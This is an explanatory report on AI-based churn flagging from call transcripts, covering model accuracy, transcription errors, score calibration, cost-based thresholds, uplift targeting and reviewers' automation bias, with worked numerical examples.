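Dialpad, which sells phone and contact-centre software, has tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports the company's comparison of 22 models, none of which had special training for the tasks. None of the tasks involved churn, but four used transcripts of real calls.

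| Task | Calls | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome of the call from 30 labels | 524 | 55% |
| Choose the purpose of the call from 30 labels | 173 | 83% |
| Say whether the call met a quality criterion | 187 | 88% |
| Say whether the agent carried out a given step | 263 | 88% |

Even on yes-or-no questions about what happened in a call, the best models disagreed with the reference label about one time in eight. The 55% for call outcomes looks much worse, but with 30 possible labels, many of the errors could be near misses. The labels may also be poor, because Dialpad took them from its operational records, and Laskar and colleagues say that nobody documented how they were produced.

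Nine of the 22 were "decision models", which choose from a list of permitted answers and give a probability for each. Most of them rarely chose "none of these", a weakness that matters for churn flags. In a test with written customer requests, eight of the nine recognised only 6% to 27% of the requests that matched nothing on the list. The exception, Google's Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 87%, and the two best general language models recognised 81% and 85%.

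Overall accuracy can hide how often a model is wrong when none of the listed options apply. A decision model called JEV was right on 92% of the requests that matched an intent on its list and 22% of those that didn't. Because four in five requests did match, it still scored 79% overall. If four in five had matched nothing, it would have scored about 35%. The requests were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to real speech. But most clients on most calls don't want to leave, so a program that identifies why a client might leave must also be able to report that it found no sign of this.

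### Checking a published figure

You can check some published results with simple arithmetic. In *Customer Retention Model Using Machine Learning for Improved User-Centric Quality of Experience*, Ibitoye, Kolade and Onifade (2025) predicted churn for 98,205 Nigerian telecoms customers from account data and written feedback. They report that their best model had 96% accuracy, 88% precision, 95% recall and an F1 of 97%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be about 91%.

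F1 always lies between precision and recall, so it can't be 97% here. The formula gives 2 × 0.88 × 0.95 / (0.88 + 0.95), or 91%.

The accuracy doesn't fit either. About 73% of the customers in the data churned. Out of 1,000 customers, 730 would churn, and a model with 95% recall would find about 694 of them. If 88% of its flags are right, it would also wrongly flag about 95 of the 270 who stayed. Adding the 36 churners it missed gives 131 errors, or an accuracy of 87%.

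One guess that nearly reproduces all four figures is that the precision and recall describe the customers who stayed, while the F1 describes those who churned. Accuracy then comes out at 95% and F1 at 97%. Taken at face value, the figures imply a false-positive rate of 35%. In a portfolio where 80 of 1,000 accounts would churn, the model would raise 76 correct flags and 322 false ones, for a precision of 19%. If the guess is right, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the same portfolio would produce 76 correct flags and 46 false ones, for a precision of 62%. Both precisions are far below 88%, because hardly any company loses 73% of its customers.

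Another thing to check is whether researchers oversampled before setting the test data aside. Ibitoye and colleagues used SMOTE, an oversampling method that evens out a lopsided data set by adding artificial customers to the smaller group, each created somewhere between two similar real ones. This is a legitimate way to train a model. But if researchers do it before they set the test data aside, artificial customers end up in the test next to the real ones they came from, and recognising these near-copies inflates the model's score. The test also becomes half churners and half stayers, whatever the true base rate.

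The paper describes applying SMOTE "during training", which is the right place, but doesn't specify whether this was done separately in each round of cross-validation, in which every part of the data takes a turn as the test set. A buyer who gets figures like these from a vendor should ask for four counts from an untouched test set: churners flagged, churners missed, stayers flagged and stayers not flagged. Every other measure at a given threshold can be calculated from these counts.

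### Errors that start in the transcript

All the software in these studies works from text. If the text is wrong, even a good classifier will give a wrong answer, often with high confidence.

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the program replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speakers actually said. The clinics' eighteen-minute call might contain 2,700 words. If the program turns "we're not leaving" into "we're now leaving" and gets everything else right, the error rate is 0.04%, which is superb, and the transcript reports a cancellation that never happened. At an error rate of 5% there would be 135 mistakes, most of them harmless. A company should therefore count separately the mistakes in words that decide flags, such as negations, competitors'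 names, prices and dates.

The KPN study can't show how much damage such mistakes do, because its annotators labelled the same transcripts that the programs analysed. The researchers also cleaned up the language of those transcripts, and live transcripts are probably rougher. Manzoor and colleagues note that real-time, word-by-word transcription is more prone to errors, which puts software that has to work during the call at a further disadvantage.

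**Accents, dialects and non-native speakers.** Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with ways of speaking that were rare in its training recordings, such as regional dialects and the speech of people using a second language. Even a perfect transcript can mislead, because someone working in a second language may sound blunter on paper than they mean to be. Sauter and colleagues give no breakdown by accent or first language, and they could have learned little from one with only 28 churn calls.

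An average false-positive rate can hide a difference between groups of clients. Suppose the software transcribes speech well for contacts at half of the 1,000 accounts in the example portfolio, and less well for the rest. In each group, 40 accounts would churn and the software flags 32 of them. The false-positive rate is 12% in the first group and 18% in the second, so the vendor can correctly advertise 15%. The first group gets about 55 false flags and the second about 83, which makes precision 37% in the first group and 28% in the second.

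To detect a difference in error rates between groups, the company needs enough labelled calls from each. A difference between 12% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance if each group has 460 clients who stayed, but it easily could be if each has only 100.

The clinics' flag began with a sentence that the software attributed to the wrong speaker. This kind of error can do more harm in a system that looks for particular facts. Account managers often bring up competitors themselves ("Are you looking at anyone else?"). If the software attributes the mention of a competitor to the client, the KPN weights add the full 8.55 to the churn side, more than any other single answer can. A general accuracy figure for speaker separation is a poor measure of this risk because it usually counts seconds of speech, not the few sentences that matter.

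Some speech-recognition programs generate text much as a language model does and can write fluent sentences that nobody said, typically during silence, noise or hold music. Whisper, the model behind the transcripts in the sales-call study, is known for this. Invented sentences are harder to spot than garbled ones because they read well. Calls with long pauses deserve a separate check.

The language model that reads the transcript can alter the words again. In the KPN study, 88% of the snippets matched the transcript exactly. Sauter and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to leftovers from anonymising the text and to transcription errors that GPT-4 "repaired" without marking the change. A repaired quotation may be closer to or further from what the customer said.

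The paper's own sample call contains a slightly worrying discrepancy. In one snippet, the customer says they are switching to a named competitor, but in the transcript printed above it, they say only that the competitor has an attractive offer. The call is an invented illustration, so this may be a slip in editing or translation. In a live system, the same discrepancy would misrepresent a customer who is comparing offers as one who has decided to leave.

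### Scores that are too confident

A flag usually comes with a score, and people take "92% risk" more seriously than "55%". Whether they should depends on the scores' calibration, which none of the measures described so far captures. KS and AUC, for instance, depend only on the order of the scores.

Software can get a score from a language model in two ways. It can read the probability that the model gives to the next word, as Manzoor and colleagues did when they used the probability of "no" as the risk that a call would fail. It can also ask the model to write a percentage. A written percentage is generated text, and may reflect how people usually write about risk more than any calculation. The model does calculate the next-word probability, but later training, which rewards answers that people like, can push it towards 0 or 1.

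Both describe the model's confidence in its answer given the transcript. Neither accounts for the chance that the transcript is wrong or that the client will change its mind. If the transcript says "we're now leaving", the model can reasonably assign 99% confidence to a churn flag based on that text.

In the Dialpad results on call outcomes, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, a decision model from OpenAI, reported confidence of 90% or more for 44% of calls, about 230 of 524. Only 75% of those answers matched the reference label. If the scores had been well calibrated, at most about 23 answers would have been wrong, but about 58 were. Doubtful labels may account for some of these.

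On other tasks, confident answers were more likely to be right. Among the customer requests, JEV was right 97% of the time when it was at least 90% confident, compared with 79% overall. Laskar and colleagues therefore suggest accepting confident answers and passing the others to a stronger model. But in 12 of its 14 confident mistakes, JEV assigned an intent to a request that matched nothing on the list. The equivalent in churn detection is a confident flag on a client who doesn't want to leave, which this arrangement would accept without further checking.

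Training on balanced data also inflates scores, but this is easy to correct. The KPN bottleneck model was trained on 100 churn calls and 100 others, so its scores reflect a churn rate of 50%. If the real share is 14%, they are too high. You can correct a score by converting it to odds, multiplying by the real odds of churn (28/172, or 0.163), and converting the result back to a probability. For example, a score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which becomes 1.47 to 1, or 59%. A score of 50% becomes 14%.

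This correction works only if the model was well calibrated on its training mix. Comparing scores with outcomes is the more general remedy. The vendor takes past accounts that nobody tried to win back, groups them by score and counts how many left. If 50 accounts scored around 90% and 30 of them left, the software should show about 60% for such accounts in future, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The vendor also has to repeat the comparison when its clients, prices or contracts change, because a score that was right for last year's portfolio can be badly off for this year's.

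## Setting the threshold: what false flags cost

Even with well-calibrated scores, a company has to decide how high a client's risk must be before it acts. That threshold depends on what the action costs and how often it works. It also depends on how many clients are likely to leave, so the same software can pay for itself at one company but not at another.

### How precision depends on the base rate

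In the example portfolio of 1,000 accounts, 80 would churn. With 80% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, the vendor's software flags 64 of these and 138 of the other 920. Precision is therefore 64 out of 202 flagged accounts, or 32%.

The general formula is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. For this portfolio, b × r is 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.064 and (1 − b) × f is 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.138, which gives 0.064 / 0.202, or 32%. The table shows what the same software would do in portfolios of 1,000 accounts with other base rates.

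| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 147 | 10% |
| 8% | 64 | 138 | 32% |
| 20% | 160 | 120 | 57% |

At a base rate of 2%, nine flags in ten are wrong, because 49 clients stay for each one that leaves. To get half of its flags right at a base rate of 8%, the vendor would have to cut the false-positive rate from 15% to 7% without losing recall.

You can use the formula to estimate what a published precision would be in your own portfolio. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) reports 67% precision and 50% recall for the highest-scoring fifth of 7,043 subscribers. These figures imply that about 27% of the subscribers churned and that the false-positive rate was about 9%. In a portfolio where 8% of clients churn, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 32%.

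### When acting on a flag pays

Suppose that acting on a true flag gains the vendor G on average and acting on a false one costs it C. If an account's probability of churn is p, acting on it is worth p × G − (1 − p) × C. That is zero when

p = C / (C + G)

This is the break-even probability. Above it the action makes money on average, and below it the action loses money.

Suppose each account brings the vendor a margin of £5,000 a year, counting only one year. A call from the account manager costs £200 in working time and keeps 20% of the clients that would otherwise leave. The vendor therefore gains £800 on a true flag (20% of £5,000, less the £200) and loses £200 on a false one. The call breaks even when the probability that the flag is true is 200 / (200 + 800), or 20%.

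The vendor could also offer a £500 discount during the call, which raises the share of leavers it keeps to 30%. Only clients that stay use the discount, so a true flag gains 30% of £4,500, less £200, which is £1,150. But a false flag now costs £700, because a client that was going to stay takes the discount too. The break-even probability rises to 700 / (700 + 1,150), or 38%.

| | Call | Call with discount |
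|---|---|---|
| Gain on a true flag | £800 | £1,150 |
| Cost of a false flag | £200 | £700 |
| Break-even probability | 20% | 38% |
| Result for all flags, base rate 2% | −£16,600 | −£84,500 |
| Result for all flags, base rate 8% | £23,600 | −£23,000 |
| Result for all flags, base rate 20% | £104,000 | £100,000 |

In the example portfolio, the 202 flags justify a call but not a discount. Even at a base rate of 20%, where the discount makes money, the plain call makes slightly more. Compared with the call, the discount gains an extra £350 on a true flag and costs an extra £500 on a false one, so it is better only for accounts with a churn risk above 59%.

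Larger discounts quickly become hard to justify. If the vendor earned the same £5,000 on the veterinary clinics, and a 15% discount (£3,600) kept half of such clients that would otherwise leave, offering it would gain £500 on average on a true flag and lose £3,800 on a false one. The vendor would need to be 88% sure that the clinics were leaving just to break even.

Losing a client costs the vendor £5,000, but a call would have saved only one in five, so each departing client the software fails to flag costs £800. The software's 16 misses cost £12,800. Calling every client to avoid them would lose £120,000.

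The least certain number here is the share of clients planning to leave who stay because of a call. If it is 10% instead of 20%, the calls lose £8,400. They break even at about 13%. Few vendors know this share to within a few percentage points.

Published estimates of the payoff sometimes leave out the cost of false flags. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* multiplies 937 churners by an assumed 25% uptake and $850 per customer to estimate about $199,000 in preserved revenue. The campaign would also reach 471 subscribers who were going to stay. If each of them took an offer worth $100, those offers alone would cost $47,100.

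*Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (Polas, 2026) estimates the cost of false flags using a cost model that is standard in research on consumer telecoms. A kept customer is worth 200 currency units, an offer costs 10, a contact costs 1, and on average 30% of churners accept. A false flag costs 11 if the loyal customer takes the offer. With these values, a true flag gains 56 on average, and the break-even churn probability is 16%. Polas stresses that the values are conventional defaults and don't come from any operator.

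Results from two of the operators in his study show how much the base rate matters. The best model ranked customers somewhat better at Orange (AUC 0.75) than at a US wireless carrier (AUC 0.70). Yet its expected profit per customer was 0.66 at Orange, where 7.3% churned, and 9.35 at the US carrier, where 28.8% did. On the same assumptions, the US carrier would earn about 8.30 per customer by contacting everyone, so the model added only about 1.05.

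### From break-even to threshold

The 32% precision is an average over all 202 flags, so it can be above the break-even probability even when many individual flags are below it. Suppose the vendor raises its threshold so that recall drops to 55% and the false-positive rate to 5%. It now has 90 flags, of which 44 are right. Calls to these accounts earn £26,000, which is £2,400 more than before. The 112 dropped flags included only 20 leavers, or 18%, so as a group they weren't worth a call. The discount lost £23,000 on the longer list but earns £18,400 on the shorter one.

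If scores are well calibrated, the vendor can skip this trial and error and use the break-even probabilities as thresholds. A single threshold for every action makes little sense, so the vendor would call clients that score above 20% and consider a discount only for the highest scores. An error in the score could then lead to the wrong action. The clinics' corrected score of 20% is right at the break-even point for a call, but the misplaced sentence raised it to 38%, the break-even point for a discount.

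Poor calibration reduces the profit from such thresholds. Polas tested what happens when an operator contacts every customer whose expected profit is positive according to the raw scores. One pretrained model, TabICL v2, underestimated churn at Orange by an average of 2.1 percentage points, so the operator would have contacted too few customers and lost 15.7% of the profit available from the same ranking. After recalibration, the loss was 6.3% or 7.5%, depending on the method. On the other four datasets, two of which were fictional teaching data, the loss was at most 3.1% for every model, so calibration seems to matter most where churn is rare.

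### When contact drives clients away

So far, we have counted only the time and discounts that the vendor spends on a false flag. But some clients who were going to stay leave after the vendor's call.

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile operator. All had been paying for extra credit on top of their monthly plan, and a larger plan would have saved them money. The operator phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, recommended one of its two largest plans and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

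Over the next three months, 10.0% of customers in the group the operator phoned churned, compared with 6.4% of those it left alone. About 1,950 more customers left than would have without the campaign. Revenue from the customers who stayed did not differ between the two groups.

Only 828 customers accepted the offer to upgrade, and 5.9% of them churned, compared with 10.1% of those who turned it down. The customers who accepted were probably less likely to leave anyway, so a manager who compared only them with the control group would have mistakenly called the campaign a success.

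Ascarza and colleagues give two explanations. The call may have broken customers' inertia by making them realise how easy it is to switch. Customers who refused the offer still changed plans more often than the control group (8.2% compared with 6.5%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who was likely to refuse. The call may also have drawn attention to what customers had been spending. Churn rose by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose usage had been falling and by 2.4 points among the rest. Falling usage is a typical input to a churn score, so the clients the software flags may include those who react worst.

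The experiment doesn't show what would happen to flagged business clients. The operator picked customers for overspending, not for their churn risk, and they could leave at the end of any month. The calls also told customers, in effect, that they had been paying too much, which is an unusual way to retain them. But in the example portfolio, if calls drove away just five of the 138 wrongly flagged clients, the £23,600 profit would become a £1,400 loss.

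### Four kinds of client

The vendor needs to know whether a client would leave without a call and whether it would leave after one. The table sorts the 202 flagged clients by both, assuming that calls keep 20% of the clients that would have left and drive away five that would have stayed.

| | Would leave if left alone | Would stay if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a call | Persuadable: 13 | Safe: 133 |
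| Leaves after a call | Lost: 51 | Provoked: 5 |

The call helps only with the 13 persuadable clients, about 6% of those flagged. Precision also counts the 51 lost clients as correct flags, though calling one of them wastes £200, just as calling a safe client does. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019), which analyses an insurer's retention campaign, describes the aim as finding customers who will stay only if contacted, without spending money on those who will very probably leave anyway.

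The consultancy Stochastic Solutions argues in a white paper that high churn scores are also a good way to find clients whom a retention call would provoke into leaving. Dissatisfied clients score high, and often little more than lethargy keeps them from leaving. A call is more likely than a less intrusive contact to prompt them to go. This explanation fits the South American result, though it also implies that calls to contented clients do little harm.

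Nobody can tell which of the four kinds a particular client is, because the vendor either calls the client or doesn't, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. It can only compare groups, by calling some clients at random, leaving similar ones alone, and subtracting one group's churn rate from the other's. The difference is the effect of the call, known in marketing as *uplift*.

Suppose an experiment shows that clients who complain about price churn at a rate of 40% if left alone and 38% after a call. Among clients whose staff never learned to use the product, the rates are 25% and 15%. The first group has the higher risk, but calling a client in it saves an average of £100 (2% of £5,000) and costs £200, for a loss of £100. Calling a client in the second group earns £300 on average. With estimates like these, the vendor no longer needs a threshold for churn risk. It can instead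 call clients in any group where a call cuts churn by more than four percentage points (£200/£5,000).

Software can form the groups automatically. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used a method called a causal forest to choose which college students to prompt to renew their financial aid, in an experiment with more than 53,000 students.

### Choosing clients by effect instead of risk

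*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) makes the best-known case for this approach. Ascarza worked with two companies that had each tested an offer on randomly chosen customers. A North American membership organisation had added a gift to its renewal letter, and a mobile operator in the Middle East had texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. She used the results to estimate how strongly each kind of customer responds, then calculated what churn would have been if the companies had targeted customers by expected response, and what it would have been if they had targeted them by risk of leaving.

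Picking customers by response rather than by risk gave lower churn. *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, a statement from the American Marketing Association, reports a difference of 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points and says that targeting the riskiest customers sometimes raised churn. That would be a large gain for any retention team, but it was calculated from experimental data, not measured in a live campaign. The customers were also offered a gift in an envelope, which is quite different from a phone call to an operations director.

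In a similar example from *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020), a mobile provider with 9% annual churn sent a retention offer to all its customers, and churn rose to 10%. When it chose 30% of customers by uplift, churn fell to 7.8%. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because it only compares one campaign with another.

Contacting high-risk customers doesn't always backfire. In a randomised experiment in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, ordinary retention calls raised the lifetime value of likely churners by 2.1%. When the company also put their friends on the call list, the increase was 6.4%. The second result depends on friends talking to each other and is hard to apply to business clients.

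Practical help may be safer than a price offer. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* describes a 2011 field experiment at a cloud-infrastructure provider, which gave 366 of 2,673 new customers guidance on basic features. The guidance halved the number who left in their first week, and these customers asked about 20% fewer questions. However, they were all new, and none had been flagged.

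*Segment Discovery* (2024) and *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) seem to describe the same randomised experiment, which compared the two ways of choosing customers at a subscription-based online shop. Messaging the 6.5% of customers with the highest estimated uplift gave a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than messaging customers by their risk score, and 3.9% higher than messaging nobody. So messaging by risk score also raised retention, by about 1.5%.

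The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the gains look too large for so few messages. If 80% of customers would have stayed anyway, the message would have had to raise retention by about 48 percentage points among those who got it. Perhaps the figures describe only part of the customer base.

*Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) has the largest dataset, covering 140 randomised text-message campaigns that a telecoms provider ran over 96 weeks, with about 580,000 customers in the data. Choosing customers by predicted response raised revenue modestly on average, and by more than 10% in some campaigns, with far fewer messages. The practical difficulty is that about 80% of the gain came from differences between customers that their account data didn't show. The researchers could detect these differences only because the provider had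 run so many experiments on the same people.

Outside churn, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using five randomised trials on subjects ranging from cash grants for poor families in India to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, though with a lot of variation. Choosing people by expected benefit worked much better than choosing by risk if the researchers gave their model part of the outcomes in advance. Without those outcomes, the data in most of the trials weren't good enough to estimate who would benefit.

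A vendor with 1,000 accounts would find it far harder to measure whether calling flagged clients reduces churn. If calls retained 20% of those who would otherwise leave, churn among flagged clients would fall from 32% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor would need about 790 flagged clients in each group, called and uncalled. At 202 flags a year, that would take nearly eight years, and the result would show only the average effect of a call, not which clients respond.

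Such a vendor can still reasonably use risk to decide which accounts to look at, but risk is a poor reason to offer a discount. The vendor can also start collecting evidence without giving up on clients at risk. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a compromise in which subscribers at higher risk have a higher chance of getting an offer, but never more than 50%, so the company always has some similar subscribers who got no offer for comparison. In simulations, this led to less churn than making the same number of offers purely at random, and it still gave the right estimate of their average effect.

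### More flags than reviewers can check

Reviewers can remove some of the false flags before anyone acts on them, but only if they have time. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 202 flags takes about 67 hours. A reviewer who gets through 20 flags a week would need just over ten weeks, and the clinics' contract will have run out by then.

The reviewer's workload doesn't fall much in a year when few clients leave. At a base rate of 2%, the software still raises 163 flags, compared with 280 at 20%. A tenfold increase in departing clients raises the number of flags only 1.7 times because most flags at the lower rate are false. A vendor should therefore plan staffing around the number of clients and the false-positive rate.

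If there are too many flags, the vendor can raise the threshold or send only some flags for review. The higher threshold described earlier would leave 90 flags, or 30 hours of work, but miss 20 more leavers. A false flag costs £700 if it leads to a discount and £200 if it leads to a call, so the reviewer should check proposed discounts first. The reviewer should also spend more time on scores near the break-even point than on very high ones, because a little new information is more likely to change the decision.

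Sorting the queue by risk alone wastes capacity when accounts differ in size. Suppose one account has a 60% risk of churn and a yearly margin of £2,000, and another has a 30% risk and a margin of £24,000. If a call costs £200 and keeps one in five clients who would otherwise leave, calling the first earns an average of £40 and calling the second earns £1,240. In an article from Rotterdam School of Management, the researcher Aurélie Lemmens likewise argues for ranking customers by the extra profit from contacting them, which she calls "profit lift". *e-Profits* (2025), which proposes a profit-based score for churn models, found that some models ranked churners well but earned nothing by that score. It also notes that the result is sensitive to the assumed costs of contacts and offers.

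Clients' patience is also limited. Ebbes and colleagues found that customers responded less the more often the company had contacted them, and that this effect faded slowly. They studied text messages, but if calls have the same effect, a needless call in spring makes a needed one in autumn less likely to work.

### Costs that clients bear

The break-even formula includes only the vendor's gains and losses, so a client that stays counts as a success even if it would be better off elsewhere. In the South American experiment, the higher churn hurt the operator, but the customers had been paying more than they needed to, and some who left may have found a better deal.

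The formula also doesn't account for who gets the false flags. In the earlier example of uneven transcription, the poorly transcribed half of the clients got 83 of the 138 false flags, but the vendor's profit is the same as if the flags were evenly spread. If the vendor responds to flags with a discount, the 28 extra false flags are worth £14,000 to these clients. If it asks for payment in advance instead, the extra flags put these clients at a disadvantage, perhaps because of an accent.

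Choosing clients by the expected effect of a call can also be unfair. A vendor that stops calling clients it considers lost may also stop fixing their complaints, although they are still paying for support. Small clients lose out in the same way if the vendor ranks accounts by profit. In her slides *Effective Customer Management*, Ascarza (2022) says that targeting is often unfair, and lists as open questions how much fairness would cost companies and whether they should bear that cost.

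Giving priority to those in greatest need doesn't necessarily mean choosing by risk. When Sharma and Wilder gave extra weight to people who were worse off to begin with, choosing by effect still usually did better than choosing by risk, provided that the effects were easy to estimate. A high churn score is also a poor measure of need, since a client may score high just because a competitor is cheaper.

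A vendor can't easily put a price on such harms, but it can work out what avoiding them would cost. If it raised the threshold again, cutting recall to 35% and the false-positive rate to 2%, 28 fewer clients would get a call they didn't need, but the calls would earn about £18,700 instead of £26,000. The vendor would then have to decide whether sparing those clients is worth £7,300.

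## Why reviewers accept wrong flags

A reviewer could dismiss the false flags and keep the true ones, which a higher threshold can't do, but only if the reviewer can tell them apart. In experiments, people who check a computer's advice often accept obvious mistakes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe two kinds of error it causes in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, such as offering the veterinary clinics a discount because of a sentence their director never said. An *omission error* is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, such as when an account manager stops worrying about a polite client who has already signed with a competitor.

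A reviewer who sees only flagged accounts can prevent commission errors but not omission errors, such as missing the 16 clients in the example portfolio who leave without being flagged.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct flags. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow software *algorithm aversion*. Any decision against the software's output is an *override*, and a company wants reviewers to override only wrong flags.

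### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose three reviewers each check all 202 of the portfolio's flags. The careful reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones, the hasty reviewer confirms 90% of both, and the distrustful reviewer confirms 50% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. These rates are invented. The results use the earlier values, in which a call gains £800 on a true flag and loses £200 on a false one, while a call with a discount gains £1,150 on a true flag and loses £700 on a false one. The results leave out the cost of the review itself.

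| | No review | Careful | Hasty | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flags confirmed | 64 | 58 | 58 | 32 |
| False flags confirmed | 138 | 41 | 124 | 14 |
| Precision | 32% | 58% | 32% | 70% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 72% | 40% |
| Result of calls | £23,600 | £37,800 | £21,200 | £22,800 |
| Result of calls with discount | −£23,000 | £37,300 | −£20,700 | £27,100 |

With the careful reviewer, the discount gains about £37,000 instead of losing £23,000. The hasty reviewer has the same effect as discarding one flag in ten at random. Precision stays at 32%, the calls earn 10% less than with no review, and the discount loses 10% less. If reviewing the 202 flags takes 67 hours at £40 an hour, the vendor also pays about £2,700 for the review.

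A reviewer who confirms 90% of the true flags has to dismiss at least 31% of the false ones for the discount to break even, but the hasty reviewer dismisses only 10%.

With the distrustful reviewer, the vendor earns less from calls than it would with no review. Half of the correctly flagged clients never get a call, and each of those calls would have been worth £800 on average. This reviewer also has the best precision, so a manager who judged reviewers by precision alone would pick the wrong one.

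### Why people let wrong outputs through

The simplest explanation is that approving a flag takes one click, while checking it properly may take 20 minutes. In a review that Romeo and Conti cite, Lyell and Coiera (2017) concluded that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. If so, reviewers will probably be better at checking whether a client said they wanted to cancel, which means listening to one sentence of audio, than at checking a forecast built from log-ins, payments and three earlier calls.

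Reviewers can accept wrong flags because they trust the software too much. Better software can make this worse, because people who rarely see it fail stop looking for failures. Duan and colleagues (2024), whose study is among the 35, found that people also carry trust over from one AI system to another, though they don't usually assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. A reviewer who has found the transcripts accurate may therefore trust the churn score too, although a different program calculates it.

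Reviewers also have limited attention. People with a heavy workload tend to concentrate on the tasks they have to do by hand and leave the automated part alone. Romeo and Conti conclude from the earlier reviews that mental overload and trust matter most, and that even a single task can cause overload if it is demanding enough. Time pressure adds to this. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it.

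Wrong flags can also get through because no one takes responsibility for checking them. The reviewer may assume that the data team has tested the software, while the data team counts on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) stressed to people choosing job applicants that they were responsible for the decision, but this made no significant difference to how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations.

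Some reviewers do check, but the flag has already influenced what they notice. Once you have read "at risk of not renewing", the director's remark that her board wants two other quotes sounds like a warning. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that doctors given a diagnosis tended to look for evidence that confirmed it, whether they believed it came from an AI or a person.

A reviewer may stop expecting false flags when they are rare, and may start dismissing flags out of habit, including true ones, when false flags are frequent. About two flags in three are false in the example portfolio, but that may not lead to habitual dismissal, because the reviewer must first find out which flags were false, and with churn that takes months.

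### Following advice that people know is unreliable

The clearest test of whether software can make people's judgments worse than they would have been alone is a series of experiments associated with the University of Deusto in Spain. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to imagine that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample showed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Participants judged 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI and then 25 without.

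The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants saw each sample with the AI's recommendation, so they could check every recommendation against the picture.

In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute varied what they told 175 students about the AI's accuracy. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the misleading samples. Those who read that 80% were correct, which is the same information, made errors on 20%. Those who read nothing about accuracy made errors on 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

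The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Participants who saw the warning followed the wrong advice about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who didn't.

The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that had no AI at all.

| | Errors on the misleading samples, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
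|---|---|---|
| AI with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

This time, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People using the faulty AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone, even when they had read the warning. The warning did seem to help once the AI was turned off. The group that hadn't read the warning still made significantly more errors than the group that never had an AI, while the group that had read it did not.

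The AI helped with some of the other samples. People without the AI misjudged 13% of the samples with the opposite mix, 40–60, while people with it misjudged 3% to 5%. But averaged over all 60 samples, the error rate was about 6% for people with the AI and about 3% for people without it.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who worked with the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong. Reviewers of client-call flags may likewise accept wrong flags even when they know the software's false-positive rate.

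The participants weren't clinicians, the task took about 13 minutes, and nothing depended on the answers. Real reviewers might take more care. But the evidence in this experiment was complete and easy to see, which is rarely true on a client account.

### Whether the direction of the error matters

A churn flag is bad news about a client, and also about an employee if the company uses the call to appraise staff. It would be useful to know whether people check bad news from software more or less carefully than good news.

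In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list showing which were correct, and a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

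| | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

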